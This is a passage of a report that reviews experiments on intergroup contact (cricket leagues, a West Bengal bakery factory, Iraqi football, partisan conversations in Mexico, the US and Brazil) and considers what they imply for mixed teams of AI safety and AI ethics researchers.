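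Clochard doubted that experimenters were good judges of their own experiments, because they claimed to meet at least one condition in all but eight of the 61 papers. So he recruited people online to read descriptions of the experiments and score each condition from 0 to 100. A second group guessed the average score, with a better chance of a bonus for accurate guesses, and Clochard used these guesses in his analysis. Averages across the papers ranged from 60 for equal status to 69 for support from authorities. No paper scored above 90 on any condition, which Clochard takes to mean that none fully met any of them. That reading is a little harsh, because an average of many people's scores will rarely get near 100 if even a few of them are unsure.

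Clochard's strangest result is that experiments scoring 10 points higher on common goals, which he combined with cooperation, had effects about 0.1 SD smaller. This difference was statistically significant only with the outside raters' scores, and was close to zero with Clochard's own scores or ChatGPT's. Scores for equal status were even less reliable, because Clochard's had almost no relation to the raters'. People who read the same description of an experiment disagreed about whether the two groups had met as equals, and judging this for a team of AI researchers from their job titles would probably be no easier.

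Even perfect scores couldn't show that a condition is useless, because experiments that differ in one condition also differ in other ways. Suppose equal status always adds 0.1 SD to the effect of contact. Researchers in a town recovering from war, where contact alone would have no effect, take great care to give everyone equal status and get an effect of 0.1 SD. Researchers on a peaceful campus, where contact alone has an effect of 0.2 SD, don't try to equalize status and get 0.2 SD. A reviewer who compared the two experiments would conclude that equal status halves the effect of contact, when it actually adds 0.1 SD.

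Something similar may explain the result for common goals. Discussions had the largest average effect in Clochard's collection, at 0.45 SD, compared with 0.16 SD for army service, though soldiers presumably share a goal more obviously than people who have met to talk. The experiments also differ too little. Each paper got a single averaged score for common goals, and these scores ran only from 43 to 86, so Clochard couldn't compare papers that fully met the condition with papers that lacked it. In Paluck, Green and Green's collection, 26 of the 27 experiments had an authority's support, which left almost nothing to compare them with.

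The better test varies a condition at random within one setting. Lowe reports that the few such experiments, including studies of Indian cricketers and Mexican political opponents, mostly found that contact worked better when the condition was present. He concludes that the conditions help but are not enough to produce large effects.

### Teammates and strangers

The reviews also disagree about how far the effects of contact generalise. Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that better attitudes usually spread from the people met to the whole outgroup, and even to outgroups that took no part. Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiments and found that effects on views of the whole outgroup were 0.14 to 0.20 SD smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people met, a gap larger than the average effect of contact. In Mousa's football league, for example, Christians from mixed teams were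 49 percentage points more likely than other Christian players to be training with Muslims six months later, but their behaviour away from the pitch hardly changed.

Clochard reports that contact works for outcomes concerning the people met and also generalises to the whole outgroup. The average effect is 0.30 SD for the whole outgroup (58 papers) and 0.23 SD for the people met (11 papers), although Clochard's text describes the effect on the people met as slightly stronger. The two sets of papers are largely different. In Clochard's direct test of the difference, the effect on the whole outgroup was 0.02 SD lower, with a standard error of 0.14. This result is consistent with no gap or with one as large as Lowe's.

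Lowe's method is better because it compares the two kinds of outcome within the same experiment, although he had only six experiments on contact alone that measured both, and six on contact plus other activities. Members of a mixed team will probably warm to each other more than to each other's fields.

Lowe and three colleagues tested one way to narrow the gap by assigning Hindus to work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Those who kept one partner formed more social and economic ties. Only those who had several partners changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither group changed its behaviour towards Muslims in general. A safety researcher who works with a single ethics researcher for a year may become friends with them but see them as an exception. Rotating partners might improve the safety researcher's view of the ethics field more,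 but lead to weaker friendships.

### The range for a future programme

Lowe estimates that the true effect of contact averages 0.08 SD and varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.1 SD. A new programme has a 50% chance of an effect between roughly 0 and 0.15 SD, and a 95% chance of one between −0.2 and 0.35 SD. On the 100-point warmth scale, the 95% range runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 7.

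About a quarter of future programmes would make relations worse, even among those that satisfy all four conditions. This can be true even though Clochard found few signs of a backlash and counted only 8 significantly negative results among 209. Few experiments are large enough to detect a 0.05 SD drop in attitudes, so a programme that caused one would normally appear in the literature as having no effect.

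Some of the harm has occurred in well-designed programmes. In Lebanon, researchers assigned Lebanese and Syrian adolescents to mixed or separate classes in a 12-week support programme. Two weeks after it ended, those from mixed classes expressed less prejudice but were 5 percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. In the West Bengal camps, boys with more outgroup teammates were 0.22 SD less willing to play with a stranger from the other religion. In both cases, the drop came mainly from the larger or more powerful group, the Lebanese and the Hindus. The Lebanon researchers suggest that participants had had enough contact with the other group for a while. Similarly, after a year of joint meetings, a safety researcher might like the ethics researchers on the team but choose not to attend their conference.

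An effect near the average would be too small to detect in a single workplace. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting 0.08 SD with one survey at the end, a researcher would need about 4,900 people, half of them in mixed teams. That is more people than there are in the co-authorship network that Roytburg and Miller mapped. If a survey of one team of 12 showed a dramatic improvement, luck or some other change at work would be a more likely explanation than contact alone.

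### Negative contact

The experimental averages include the effects of bad encounters, because researchers compare everyone they assigned to contact with everyone they didn't. *The contact hypothesis and the virtual revolution* (2023) summarises separate research suggesting that bad encounters are much rarer than good ones in everyday life, but may raise prejudice by more than good ones lower it. People may also be quicker to blame a whole group for a bad encounter than to credit it for a good one.

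The surveys described in *Can Caring Create Prejudice?* (2016) give conflicting results on whether positive or negative contact has more influence on attitudes. Among Europeans asked about people from neighbouring countries, negative contact was a third as common as positive contact but had more influence. In a sample of 1,383 Germans, positive contact with foreigners predicted attitudes towards Muslims better than negative contact did. Surveys can't resolve this, because a prejudiced person may remember an ordinary conversation as an unpleasant one.

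In *Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact*, a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues (2024) conclude that bad contact has stronger effects than good contact, especially when people have both the opportunity and the motivation to opt out. The damage was smaller among people who had little chance to avoid the contact or who wanted it, according to Durham University's *New research on negative social contact* (2024). A plausible reason is that people who have to keep working with a colleague after a bad meeting may later see that colleague apologise or do something useful, which they would miss if they could walk away.

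Paolini and colleagues want the designers of contact programmes to plan for self-selection, which reviewers of contact research usually treat as a source of bias in their estimates. This is an argument against seating AI safety and AI ethics researchers together without giving them a shared task. After one bad argument, an ethics researcher can avoid talking to the safety researcher at the next desk for the rest of the year, unless the two have a joint report to deliver.

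People forced into contact may have more bad encounters at first, and *Can Caring Create Prejudice?* notes that people who have repeated contact at work often report negative contact. Using volunteers avoids this problem, but they also have the least prejudice for contact to reduce. A sensible compromise might be to let researchers choose whether to join a mixed team, then make it hard for those who join to avoid each other.

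### How far the participants are from AI researchers

Of Lowe's 41 experiments, 29% concerned ethnicity or caste and 20% concerned immigrants, refugees or displaced people. Religion and political affiliation accounted for 15% each. Most of the others dealt with gender, social class or relations with the police. None brought together people from two academic fields. One experiment in Clochard's collection paired meat eaters with people who avoid meat, two groups that disagree about ethics.

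Of the large categories, political opponents are probably the most similar to safety and ethics researchers, who also disagree about what matters and can change sides. In one experiment, American Democrats and Republicans who chatted with each other online about the 2020 election were 0.36 SD less hostile to the other party three days later than people who had written an essay about it on their own. But nearly all the political experiments took place online, where effects were about 0.25 SD larger than in person. Lowe suggests that people may feel less anxious online, or that online researchers may run their experiments more carefully. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. AI researchers in a shared office would lose any reduction in anxiety that comes from meeting online, and they would certainly guess the purpose of a mixed team.

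Participants' age is less of an obstacle to applying this evidence to researchers than it was in 2019, since about half of Lowe's experiments had participants with an average age above 25. In Clochard's collection, the average effect was 0.20 SD in experiments on people aged about 25 or older and 0.33 SD in experiments on people aged 18 to 25. The difference may be due to chance or to better methods in the studies of older participants.

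The participants' starting attitudes are harder to adjust for. Clochard complains that contact papers seldom explain what their initial measures of prejudice mean, so a reader can't tell whether participants began with hatred or mild unease. AI researchers probably start with less prejudice than the footballers in Qaraqosh, which leaves less room for improvement, but improvement could be easier because they have no war or displacement to forgive.

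Colleagues on a mixed team would spend far more time together than most participants in the experiments did. The median experiment in Lowe's review involved one hour of contact, and in half of the programmes each participant met only one member of the outgroup. Neither Lowe nor Clochard found that longer contact had larger effects, although a year of shared work ought to have more effect than an hour of conversation.

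## Shared goals and cooperation: cricket teams and a factory in India

Two experiments in India kept groups in contact for far longer than the usual hour, and both varied what the participants did together. Lowe reports that only about one in three of the preregistered experiments tested more than one type of contact. Comparing types of contact is useful to an employer because a manager can decide which safety and ethics researchers work together, what they work on, and whom they compete with.

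### Playing with and playing against

Caste is a hereditary system of rank that still affects whom many Indians befriend, marry and trade with. For *Types of Contact* (2021), the economist Matt Lowe recruited 1,261 young men from different castes in rural Uttar Pradesh, a state in northern India. He randomly assigned them either to play in cricket leagues for a month or to a comparison group that didn't play. He also randomly assigned players to mixed-caste or single-caste teams, and drew each team's opponents by lot. Chance therefore determined how many men from other castes each player had as teammates (collaborative contact) and as opponents (adversarial contact).

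After the leagues, Lowe asked the men about their friends and had them vote on who should receive cricket rewards, pick teammates for a future match, and take part in a trading exercise with real money. Men with teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines and favoured their own caste 33% less in the vote. They also picked better players and traded more with other castes, which earned them more money. Playing against other castes brought no such benefits and made relations worse on some measures. Even so, the leagues as a whole reduced divisions between castes.

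Opponents in a cricket match play under the same rules, in equal numbers and with the organizer's approval, so they arguably have equal status and the support of an authority. But they have no common goal and no reason to cooperate. The leagues are therefore good evidence that common goals and cooperation matter, at least when the alternative is rivalry.

Rivalry may not always cause harm. Mousa's *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* found that matches between all-Christian and mixed teams produced no more yellow and red cards than other matches, and that Christians on all-Christian teams did not become more prejudiced over the season. Lowe's evidence on opponents is stronger, though, because he compared men who had faced different opponents by chance, while Mousa followed changes in attitudes over time.

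A safety team and an ethics team that bid for the same budget are opponents in roughly this sense. Their rivalry could do more damage than a cricket match because the losers may have to cut jobs and the rivalry has no fixed end.

### Individual pay

Lowe also randomly assigned players to be paid for their own performance or for their team's. Having teammates from other castes was beneficial even when players were paid individually, which suggests that the benefit of cooperation did not depend on shared financial interests.

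The rules of cricket probably explain why. Two batters are on the field at a time, and they score many of their runs by running to swap ends, so a man whose pay depends only on his own runs still needs his partner to run. The team also wins or loses as a whole, whatever each player earns, and most players want to win.

For employers, this suggests that individual performance reviews need not ruin a mixed team whose members can only succeed together. It is less encouraging for teams whose researchers have separate projects and meet once a fortnight to describe them. Lowe told the American Economic Association that schools could replace some individual projects with small group ones, and give people "shared goals where they can succeed and fail together." Most research teams could do the same without changing anyone's salary.

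### Task dependency in a factory

Cricket can show that contact between groups works better among teammates than between opponents, but it can't show how closely teammates need to work together. The economist Arkadev Ghosh (2023) studied this question in *Religious Divisions and Production Technology*, at a factory in West Bengal that makes packaged bakery products. Its workers are Hindus and Muslims, two groups with a long history of conflict in India.

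To measure task dependency, Ghosh had research assistants visit each section of the factory with a stopwatch and record how many minutes out of ten the workers had to coordinate to keep production going. Workers had to coordinate for nine or ten minutes in high-dependency tasks and for two minutes, on average, in low-dependency ones. Work on a fast conveyor belt is high-dependency. Each worker picks up every second or third item, and if one can't keep up, the supervisor may have to slow the machine for everybody. Nobody can take a break unless a teammate covers for him. Work in the mixing room is low-dependency. One man weighs the ingredients, another arranges buckets of flour and a third does the mixing, so each can work for a while without the others.

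The experiment involved 586 men, 480 Hindu and 106 Muslim. About half of the Hindus had previously worked in all-Hindu teams, whereas every Muslim had worked with Hindus. Ghosh randomly assigned the men to all-Hindu teams or to mixed teams that were typically 35% to 40% Muslim, and kept the teams together from November 2019 to March 2020. Each production line is a series of high- and low-dependency tasks. Ghosh mixed only the high-dependency teams on some lines and only the low-dependency teams on others. He then compared the output of whole lines and supervisors' daily ratings of each team.

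Lines with mixed high-dependency teams produced about 5% less than the others over the four months. The gap shrank from more than 20% at the start to less than 1% by the end. Judging by supervisors' ratings, the loss came from the high-dependency teams, where mixed teams scored slightly lower than all-Hindu ones. Mixing made no clear difference in low-dependency tasks. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Ghosh (2025), reports the same pattern.

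Ghosh had only 15 line-level teams to compare, and when he counted boxes instead of individual items, he could not rule out zero loss with his more cautious test. Mixing had a larger effect on the raw ratings in high-dependency tasks than in low-dependency ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). It was clearer (p = 0.05) when Ghosh looked only at whether each rating was above the median. The recovery is more convincing because it appears in both the lines' output and the high-dependency teams' ratings.

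### Friction

Mixed teams had more trouble between their members. In a telephone survey at the end, their workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to say that a given teammate didn't make enough effort (the average across all teams was 14%). They were also 4 points more likely to say that a given teammate had blamed them for poor performance (the average was 8%).

Mixing increased blame even where it didn't reduce output. The rate of blame rose by 8 points in low-dependency tasks and by 3 points in high-dependency ones. Ghosh suggests that blame is easier to assign when people work separately, because supervisors can more easily see who is at fault. Quarrels didn't reduce output in low-dependency teams because one man's slowness didn't immediately hold up the others. So a manager whose mixed team delivers everything on time can't conclude that its members get along, since they may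 just not depend on each other very much.

Religious politics outside the factory also affected the work. In December 2019 India passed the Citizenship Amendment Act, which many people regard as discriminating against Muslims, and riots followed in Delhi. During this period, mixed teams did worse even in low-dependency tasks. A public quarrel as large as the one over the pause letter could similarly disturb researchers who had been working together without difficulty.

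### Who paid for the recovery

Ghosh argues that the Muslim workers bore most of the burden of making the mixed teams work. In his account, Hindus with little experience of Muslim colleagues underestimated how hard those colleagues would work. In a high-dependency task, one person's effort is largely wasted if the others don't match it, so these Hindus held back. The Muslims already knew what Hindu colleagues were like and worked hard anyway. The teams then had good days more often than the Hindus had expected, and the Hindus gradually revised their opinion and worked harder.

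Several findings fit this account. Muslims were more likely than Hindus to give up their breaks for teammates, especially Hindu teammates. Mixed teams whose Hindu members had more past experience with Muslims lost little or no output. The factory paid a flat monthly wage, so the men didn't adapt to earn a daily bonus, although prolonged poor performance could lead to demotion.

A rival explanation is that the Muslims were less productive at first. Ghosh can't test this directly, because there were no all-Muslim teams. But if they were, output should have fallen in low-dependency tasks too, and the loss shouldn't have depended on whether their Hindu teammates had worked with Muslims before. Muslims were also as likely to have been promoted as Hindus with the same schooling and length of service.

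If Ghosh is right, the length of the assignment matters in a way that can't be seen in averages across experiments. People in the minority have a reason to make an extra effort only if they expect the team to last long enough for them to benefit. An ethics researcher who joins a safety team for three weeks might reasonably decide not to make that effort.

### Better attitudes where the work was linked

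Attitudes improved most in the teams that had lost the most output. Hindus in mixed high-dependency teams were 17 percentage points more likely than those in comparable all-Hindu teams to say they were always comfortable taking orders from Muslims. Since 74% had said so before the experiment, this is an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, several times the average for contact alone. They were also more comfortable communicating with Muslims and more willing to join a mixed team in future. Among Hindus in low-dependency tasks, mixing had no statistically significant effect on any of the three answers.

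One reason for caution is that Ghosh didn't assign the tasks themselves at random. Most men stayed in the section where they already worked. The factory normally fills vacancies first come, first served, so the workers in the two kinds of task were similar, but the tasks differ in more than dependency. High-dependency teams tend to be larger, so a Hindu in a mixed one would usually have had more Muslim teammates. Meeting more Muslims, rather than depending on them, may have changed his mind. The gap between the two kinds of task was clear for communication (p below 0.01), but less clear for joining a mixed team (p = 0.07) and for taking orders (p = 0.11).

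The answers are also self-reports, given by telephone because of the pandemic. Ghosh had to leave out questions about political preferences because workers might have been uncomfortable discussing them by phone. He also can't estimate how mixing affected the attitudes of the Muslims, who apparently did most of the adapting, because every Muslim was on a mixed team.

These results create a dilemma for managers. In *Hindu-Muslim relations in an Indian factory*, Ghosh warns that firms may integrate only jobs where mixing doesn't affect productivity, which would deprive people of the chance to learn to work together. He also surveyed more than 100 supervisors at five firms. Between 30% and 50% correctly predicted the results, and 90% said they wouldn't separate workers by religion even if mixing them reduced output. A quarter expected the losses to fade. Their main concern was that segregation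 would leave the workplace vulnerable to political tensions from outside.

### Football in Iraq

Mousa's study of football leagues measured behaviour both within football and away from it. This makes it a better test of how people behave outside the shared activity than a Hindu factory worker's comfort with a Muslim supervisor or willingness to join a mixed team. Mousa recruited 42 of the roughly 45 amateur Christian teams in two Iraqi cities. The Islamic State had driven the players from their homes, and many Christians believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit.

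The effects within football were large. Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win the sportsmanship prize, more than the "over 15" in Müller and colleagues' textbook chapter. They were 13 points more likely to accept a place on a mixed team next season. The increase in training with Muslims was still there six months later. It wasn't only due to players keeping the same teammates, because 15% of the mixed teams recruited more Muslim players from other teams or the neighbourhood.

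Mousa ran several tests away from football. She gave each player an $8 voucher for the restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, a 40-minute drive away. She also invited the players to a dinner with traditional dancing, where they would meet Muslim players' families, and let each one donate his $1 survey payment to either a Christian organization or a neutral charity. Having Muslim teammates made no detectable difference to any of these choices. It also didn't make Christians more comfortable with Muslim neighbours or less inclined to blame Muslim civilians for Christian suffering. It did strengthen their belief in national unity, by 0.43 SD, mainly because more of them came to see Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions as arbitrary. Apparently, their view of divisions in the abstract was easier to change than their view of Muslims.

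These choices differ in the effort they require as well as in whom they concern. Voting for a footballer takes no effort, while a trip to Mosul takes time, fuel and some courage. Part of what looks like a failure to generalise may therefore be reluctance to do anything difficult, as Mousa acknowledges. The same distinction would matter on a mixed team of AI researchers. After a successful project, an ethics researcher might readily invite a different safety researcher to join the next one, but defending AI safety to sceptical friends in the ethics field would take more courage.

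Mousa found one hint that success might extend the effects of contact to strangers. Players on mixed teams that reached the final did become more tolerant of Muslim strangers, whereas success on an all-Christian team had little effect on tolerance. She hadn't planned this analysis in advance and couldn't randomly choose which teams won, so the successful teams may have differed from the start. Still, the result is a reason to start a mixed team of researchers on a project it can probably finish.

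### The youth camps

Cooperation can also make people less interested in strangers from the other group, as it did at the West Bengal youth camps, where boys with more teammates from the other religion were less willing to play with a stranger from it. The boys had two weeks of sport and civics training, and a random selection of them also took part in collective rituals, such as singing the national anthem, wearing uniforms, chanting during matches and dancing in time (Ghosh, Kundu and colleagues, 2026, *Creating Cohesive Communities*). Few workplaces could give people so many reasons to feel part of a single group.

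Two weeks may have been too short. In the factory, the first two weeks fell in the worst part of the experiment. If Ghosh had stopped then, he would have found a large loss of output and no sign that it was temporary. He surveyed attitudes only before and after the experiment, so the Hindus may have thought less of their Muslim teammates before they thought more of them. The camps may have ended at a similar low point, but this is a guess, and teenage boys on a sports field differ from factory workers in many ways. The camps' result also fits the Lebanon study's suggestion that people sometimes feel they have had enough contact for a while.

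### From a conveyor belt to a research report

Writing an evaluation together is probably the closest that safety and ethics researchers come to a high-dependency task. Suppose a team is testing whether an AI system gives dangerous medical advice, and whether its advice is worse for some groups of patients. The researchers have to agree on what counts as a bad answer before anyone can score the results, and if one of them changes the scoring rule, the others have to redo their analysis. The task would be closer to low-dependency if the safety researcher tested for dangerous answers, the ethics researcher tested for unequal ones, and an editor combined their chapters. The factory evidence suggests that joint writing would be slower at first but do more to improve attitudes, while parallel work would run smoothly but change attitudes little.

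The analogy to research is loose. Co-authors often work alone for days, so almost all research would count as low-dependency by Ghosh's time-based measure. As on the conveyor belt, one person's mistake can spoil everyone's work, but it may take weeks for anyone to notice, so the pressure to cooperate is weaker.

A bigger difference is that the factory workers agreed about what they were making. A Hindu who doubted his Muslim teammate's effort could count the trays at the end of the shift. A safety researcher who doubts that an ethics colleague's test measures anything important has no agreed output to check, and the colleague may have the same doubt about the safety researcher's tests. Working closely together should reduce suspicions about effort and competence, since each can watch the other work. It's less likely to settle what the evaluation ought to measure, so the early loss of output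 might last longer than four months or never fully disappear.

The factory result also suggests who would have to adapt. If three ethics researchers join seven safety researchers, the three will probably have to learn the majority's software, vocabulary and habits of argument, while the seven wait for evidence that the newcomers are competent. The Muslim workers eventually benefited from a better-functioning team. Ethics researchers who suspect that the company wants them mainly for appearances have less reason to expect a benefit, and may refuse to make the effort.

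A manager who reviewed such a team after a month would see missed deadlines and complaints, and the obvious remedy would be to split the evaluation into separate chapters. That would probably restore the team's output, but it would also turn a high-dependency task into a low-dependency one. In the factory, Hindus in low-dependency teams had much the same opinion of Muslims after four months as if they had never worked with them.

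## Equal status: political opponents paired in Mexico

The cricket and bakery experiments varied how closely people worked together, but neither randomly put one group in charge of the other, so they are poor evidence on equal status. Reviews haven't settled whether equal status matters, partly because readers of the same experiment disagree about whether its groups met as equals. Greene, Rossiter and colleagues (2025), in *Interacting as equals reduces partisan polarization in Mexico*, avoided this problem by controlling status directly. They paired 2,454 Mexicans with strangers who sympathised with an opposing party, and randomly assigned whether the two would work as equals.

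### Leaders and followers

One partner in each pair supported Morena, the governing party, and the other didn't. They met in an online chat room and knew each other's political side. Each pair was asked to rank priorities in life by their importance to Mexicans, for a brochure that would teach university students about the country. They were also asked to answer trivia questions about current events, with a prize draw for people who got at least two right. Partners could discuss their answers, but each filled in a separate form.

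Pairs had equal status when both partners' answers went into the brochure and the draw. In unequal pairs, one partner became the leader and the other the follower, and only the leader's answers counted. The researchers encouraged followers to argue their case and leaders to listen. People in a comparison group did the same tasks alone, which separated the effect of contact from the effect of the tasks.

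Greene and colleagues then measured tolerant behaviour. Their planned measures included how much money participants would share with a supporter of the other side and whether they would join more politically mixed meetings. Immediately after the chat, contact had increased tolerant behaviour in both equal and unequal pairs. Three weeks later, only the effect of equal contact remained.

An employer who surveyed participants at the end of a workshop would therefore have concluded that status made no difference. The delay may also help explain why the experiments in Lowe's review that met all four conditions did no better than the rest, since a survey taken too early could miss the benefit of equal status.

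The advantage of equal contact may be smaller than it sounds, though. An effect of 0.10 SD can be statistically significant when an effect of 0.07 SD is not, so an effect that lasts and one that fades may be close in size.

### What the experiment leaves out

Having one's answers counted is part of status at work, and an employer can change it without changing anyone's salary. But the Mexican partners did not differ in pay, rank or job security. Their inequality lasted less than half an hour, and a follower who lost an argument lost at most a chance at a small prize. The roles were also assigned at random, so nobody had reason to feel insulted. By contrast, a researcher whose comments the company can ignore will probably suspect that it values their field less.

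The partners also had no say in the questions. The researchers wanted to bring out shared values, so they chose life priorities on which they expected most Mexicans to agree. It hardly matters whose answer counts when two people would give the same one, so the experiment probably understates the damage that unequal status would do on a team divided over whether a model is safe to release.

Two people can also have equal votes but an unequal say over what they vote on. Suppose a safety researcher and an ethics researcher must both approve an evaluation, but the safety researcher has already decided what it will measure. They have equal status by the standard of the Mexican experiment, even though the ethics researcher can only accept or reject the safety researcher's choice.

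Unequal contact still did some good at first, so joint work may be worthwhile even at a company that can't give both groups the same authority. Regular meetings might renew the effect before it fades, but Greene and colleagues didn't test this because they paired people only once.

### Talking about what divides people

The Mexican pairs had little to argue about. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, tested what happens when political opponents discuss their disagreement. In their first experiment, 478 Americans talked by video for about 12 minutes with a supporter of the other party. They were all assigned to discuss their idea of a perfect day, but only some of them learned beforehand which party the other person supported.

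Those who knew felt 9 degrees warmer towards the other party's voters on a 100-degree scale, an effect of 0.34 SD. Santoro and Broockman equate this to reversing two decades of growing dislike. Three months later, the effect had disappeared (−0.02 SD).

Both groups had similar chats with similar people, so the gain came from knowing that the pleasant stranger was an opponent. This fits the idea that contact improves people's view of a group only if they see the person they met as a member of it.

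The second experiment, with 338 people, added two political topics. Some pairs discussed what they liked about their own party, and others discussed what they disliked about the other party. The perfect-day conversation again increased warmth, by 0.41 SD. Neither political topic had a statistically significant effect, and people who discussed politics were clearly less warm towards the other side than people who discussed their perfect day. Those who discussed what they liked about their own party also felt less listened to, by 0.67 SD.

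Criticism went better than praise. Pairs who discussed the other party's flaws talked for a median of 18 minutes, compared with less than 14 for every other topic, and were more convinced afterwards that dialogue between the parties was important (0.37 SD). Their warmth towards the other side also rose by 0.15 SD, but this could easily be chance. In the recordings, many people agreed with complaints about their own party.

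Mixed teams often begin with each side presenting its work, which resembles the topic that left people feeling unheard. It might be better to ask each researcher what bothers them about the other field and let a colleague from that field respond. A safety researcher might admit that estimates of the chance of catastrophe rest on little evidence, and an ethics researcher might admit that some audits change nothing. But such admissions are easier to make to a stranger than to a colleague who may bring them up at the next budget meeting.

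The political conversations may have gone badly because the topics reminded people that they were Democrats or Republicans, rather than because people disagreed. Santoro and Broockman deliberately avoided single policy issues, on which supporters of the two parties often agree. However, *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* (2024) found that discussions reduced polarization less when the voters disagreed, which suggests that disagreement does matter.

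The friendly conversations had no detectable effect on participants' policy views or their willingness to discuss politics with the other side. This suggests that having lunch together is unlikely to reduce a mixed team's useful disagreements about AI risk, but also unlikely to make anyone more willing to discuss them.

Santoro and Broockman think equal status may have been the only one of Allport's conditions that their conversations met. Participants on both sides felt equally respected, but this was evidently not enough for the effect to last three months. Greene and colleagues' pairs also had a joint task, but three weeks is too short to tell whether their effect would have lasted longer.

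### People who stay away

Santoro and Broockman invited 4,506 people to the first experiment, but only about one in nine had a conversation. Some had technical trouble or found no partner, but anyone who hated the idea of a video call with a stranger could also stay away. In *Breaking the Bubble*, Blattner and Rasocha (2025) studied the people who avoid such conversations. They recruited more than 5,000 Brazilians through advertisements that didn't mention politics, then asked each for the lowest payment they would accept to discuss politics for half an hour with someone from the other side of the left–right divide.

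People wanted an average of 45 reais (about $8) to have a political conversation with an opponent, twice what they wanted for one with someone on their own side. Of those asked, 63% predicted that a conversation with an opponent would end in a hostile confrontation, compared with 9% for a conversation with an ally. The most hostile people expected the worst and were the most eager to avoid the conversation.

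Blattner and Rasocha then offered 104 reais, about twice the daily minimum wage, which was enough for roughly 80% of participants. They randomly assigned some of these people to a conversation and others to a video about cooking or travel. Among those assigned to a conversation, 89% stayed for the full half hour and more than 40% stayed for over an hour.

The conversations reduced hostility by about 0.4 SD on a scale of warmth. The share of people who said they would rather give a real cash transfer to a well-off household on their own side than to a very poor one on the other side also fell, from 11% to 4%. The effect on warmth shrank considerably over the following weeks, but both effects were still there after three months.

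The most hostile half of participants improved more than twice as much as the rest. Their conversations were, if anything, slightly worse, but they had expected something so unpleasant that an ordinary conversation surprised them more. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) also links lower polarization to contradicting what partisans expect of each other. Participants randomly paired with a more hostile partner also improved more than others.

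Several differences may explain why political conversations worked in Brazil after failing in the United States. The Brazilian conversations were longer and dealt with policy questions, not the merits of the parties. Participants also began by reading a profile of their partner, which included what made that person happy and what worried them. Finally, the Brazilians who had conversations were compared with people who had watched a video, which was a lower bar than in the United States, where the comparison group had just enjoyed a friendly chat.

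### Volunteers

If the Brazilian results carry over to AI researchers, a workshop open to anyone interested will attract people who already get on with the other field, and those with the most to gain will stay away. This counts against letting researchers choose whether to join a mixed team, which looked like a sensible way to avoid bad encounters.

Blattner and Rasocha proposed paying people to take part. In their simulations, modest payments reduced hostility more than a volunteer scheme at any budget, although flat payments above 120 reais were less cost-effective than relying on volunteers. Much of the advantage came from lower advertising costs, because a volunteer scheme spends most of its money reaching people who don't sign up. An employer can already reach its own staff, so it would gain less from paying them. It could still attract some reluctant researchers by giving them time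 off other work or credit towards promotion.

Blattner and Rasocha paid reluctant people to talk to opponents but did not force anyone. Roughly a fifth of the Brazilians wanted more than 104 reais for a conversation, so the researchers never assigned them to one, and nobody knows how they would have reacted. Some of them instead watched a short video that corrected common misconceptions about the other side and showed people before and after such a conversation. The video reduced hostility in the short run by about as much as a real conversation did. A company might therefore show sceptical researchers a recording of colleagues discussing a joint project before asking them to join one.

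The conversations made people slightly less inclined to leave a job if they learned that their co-workers were from the other side (0.1 SD), but no more willing to accept a job where most co-workers would be from that side.

Some AI researchers may have better grounds for pessimism than the Brazilians, who were predicting how a stranger would behave. A researcher whom members of the other field have ridiculed is predicting from experience, so the pleasant surprise may be smaller or absent. The Brazilians also never had to see their partners again after a bad conversation, whereas members of a mixed team would have to keep working together.

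The Brazilian conversations also made the left–right positions of the more hostile and avoidant participants less extreme, by about 0.1 standard deviations. This change is small, but half an hour of discussing policy changed people's opinions more than the American conversations about a perfect day did.

### When harmony hides a grievance

Members of the weaker group may have good reason to be angry, although this report has so far treated less hostility as an improvement. In 2005, John Dixon and other critics of contact research argued that friendly relations can distract disadvantaged people from injustice and make them less willing to oppose it.

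Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009), in *The Irony of Harmony*, tested this argument in a laboratory. They divided students into two groups and gave one the power to hand out course credits. Before it handed them out, members of the two groups discussed either what the groups had in common or how they differed. The students without power expected fairer treatment after discussing what the groups had in common. They also paid less attention to the inequality between the groups, according to an Association for Psychological Science article about the study, also titled *The Irony of Harmony*. But the students with power favoured their own group after either discussion.

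Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Israeli Arabs. Those with more Jewish friends saw Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer supported social change less. A survey can't establish which came first, but the pattern matches the experiment's results.

Something similar could happen on a mixed team if one group has less authority. That group's members might enjoy the work, come to trust their colleagues and stop asking why only the other group can delay a release. Their manager would see fewer complaints and might take this as proof that the team was a success.

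### How much contact quiets complaint

In *A large-scale test of the link between intergroup contact and support for social change*, Hässler, Ullrich and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern among 12,997 people in 69 countries. They correlated several measures of contact, such as the number of friends in the other group, with several measures of support for equality, such as willingness to attend a protest. The table gives the average correlation and the range across combinations of measures.

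| Group | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majorities | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| Heterosexual people who are not transgender | 0.23 | −0.11 to 0.43 |
| Ethnic minorities | −0.04 | −0.28 to 0.21 |
| Sexual and gender minorities | −0.09 | −0.37 to 0.15 |

Members of disadvantaged groups with more contact were slightly less supportive of change, as the critics predicted, though they tended to be more willing to work with the other group for equality. Members of advantaged groups with more contact were more supportive of change, and this link was stronger.

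Hässler and colleagues point out that an advantaged group's goodwill is of little use if the disadvantaged group stops raising its complaints, so the two tendencies don't simply cancel out. On a research team, sympathetic colleagues can't support an objection if nobody raises it.

*Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) pooled 98 studies of 213,085 people from disadvantaged groups. People with more contact perceived slightly less injustice (a correlation of −0.07), were slightly less likely to take collective action (−0.06) and gave slightly less support to policies that would help their group (−0.07). A correlation of −0.07 accounts for about half a percent of the variation between people. The link with perceived injustice was stronger, at −0.13, in studies of direct, positive contact among adults, the kind the critics had in mind and that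 a mixed team is supposed to provide.

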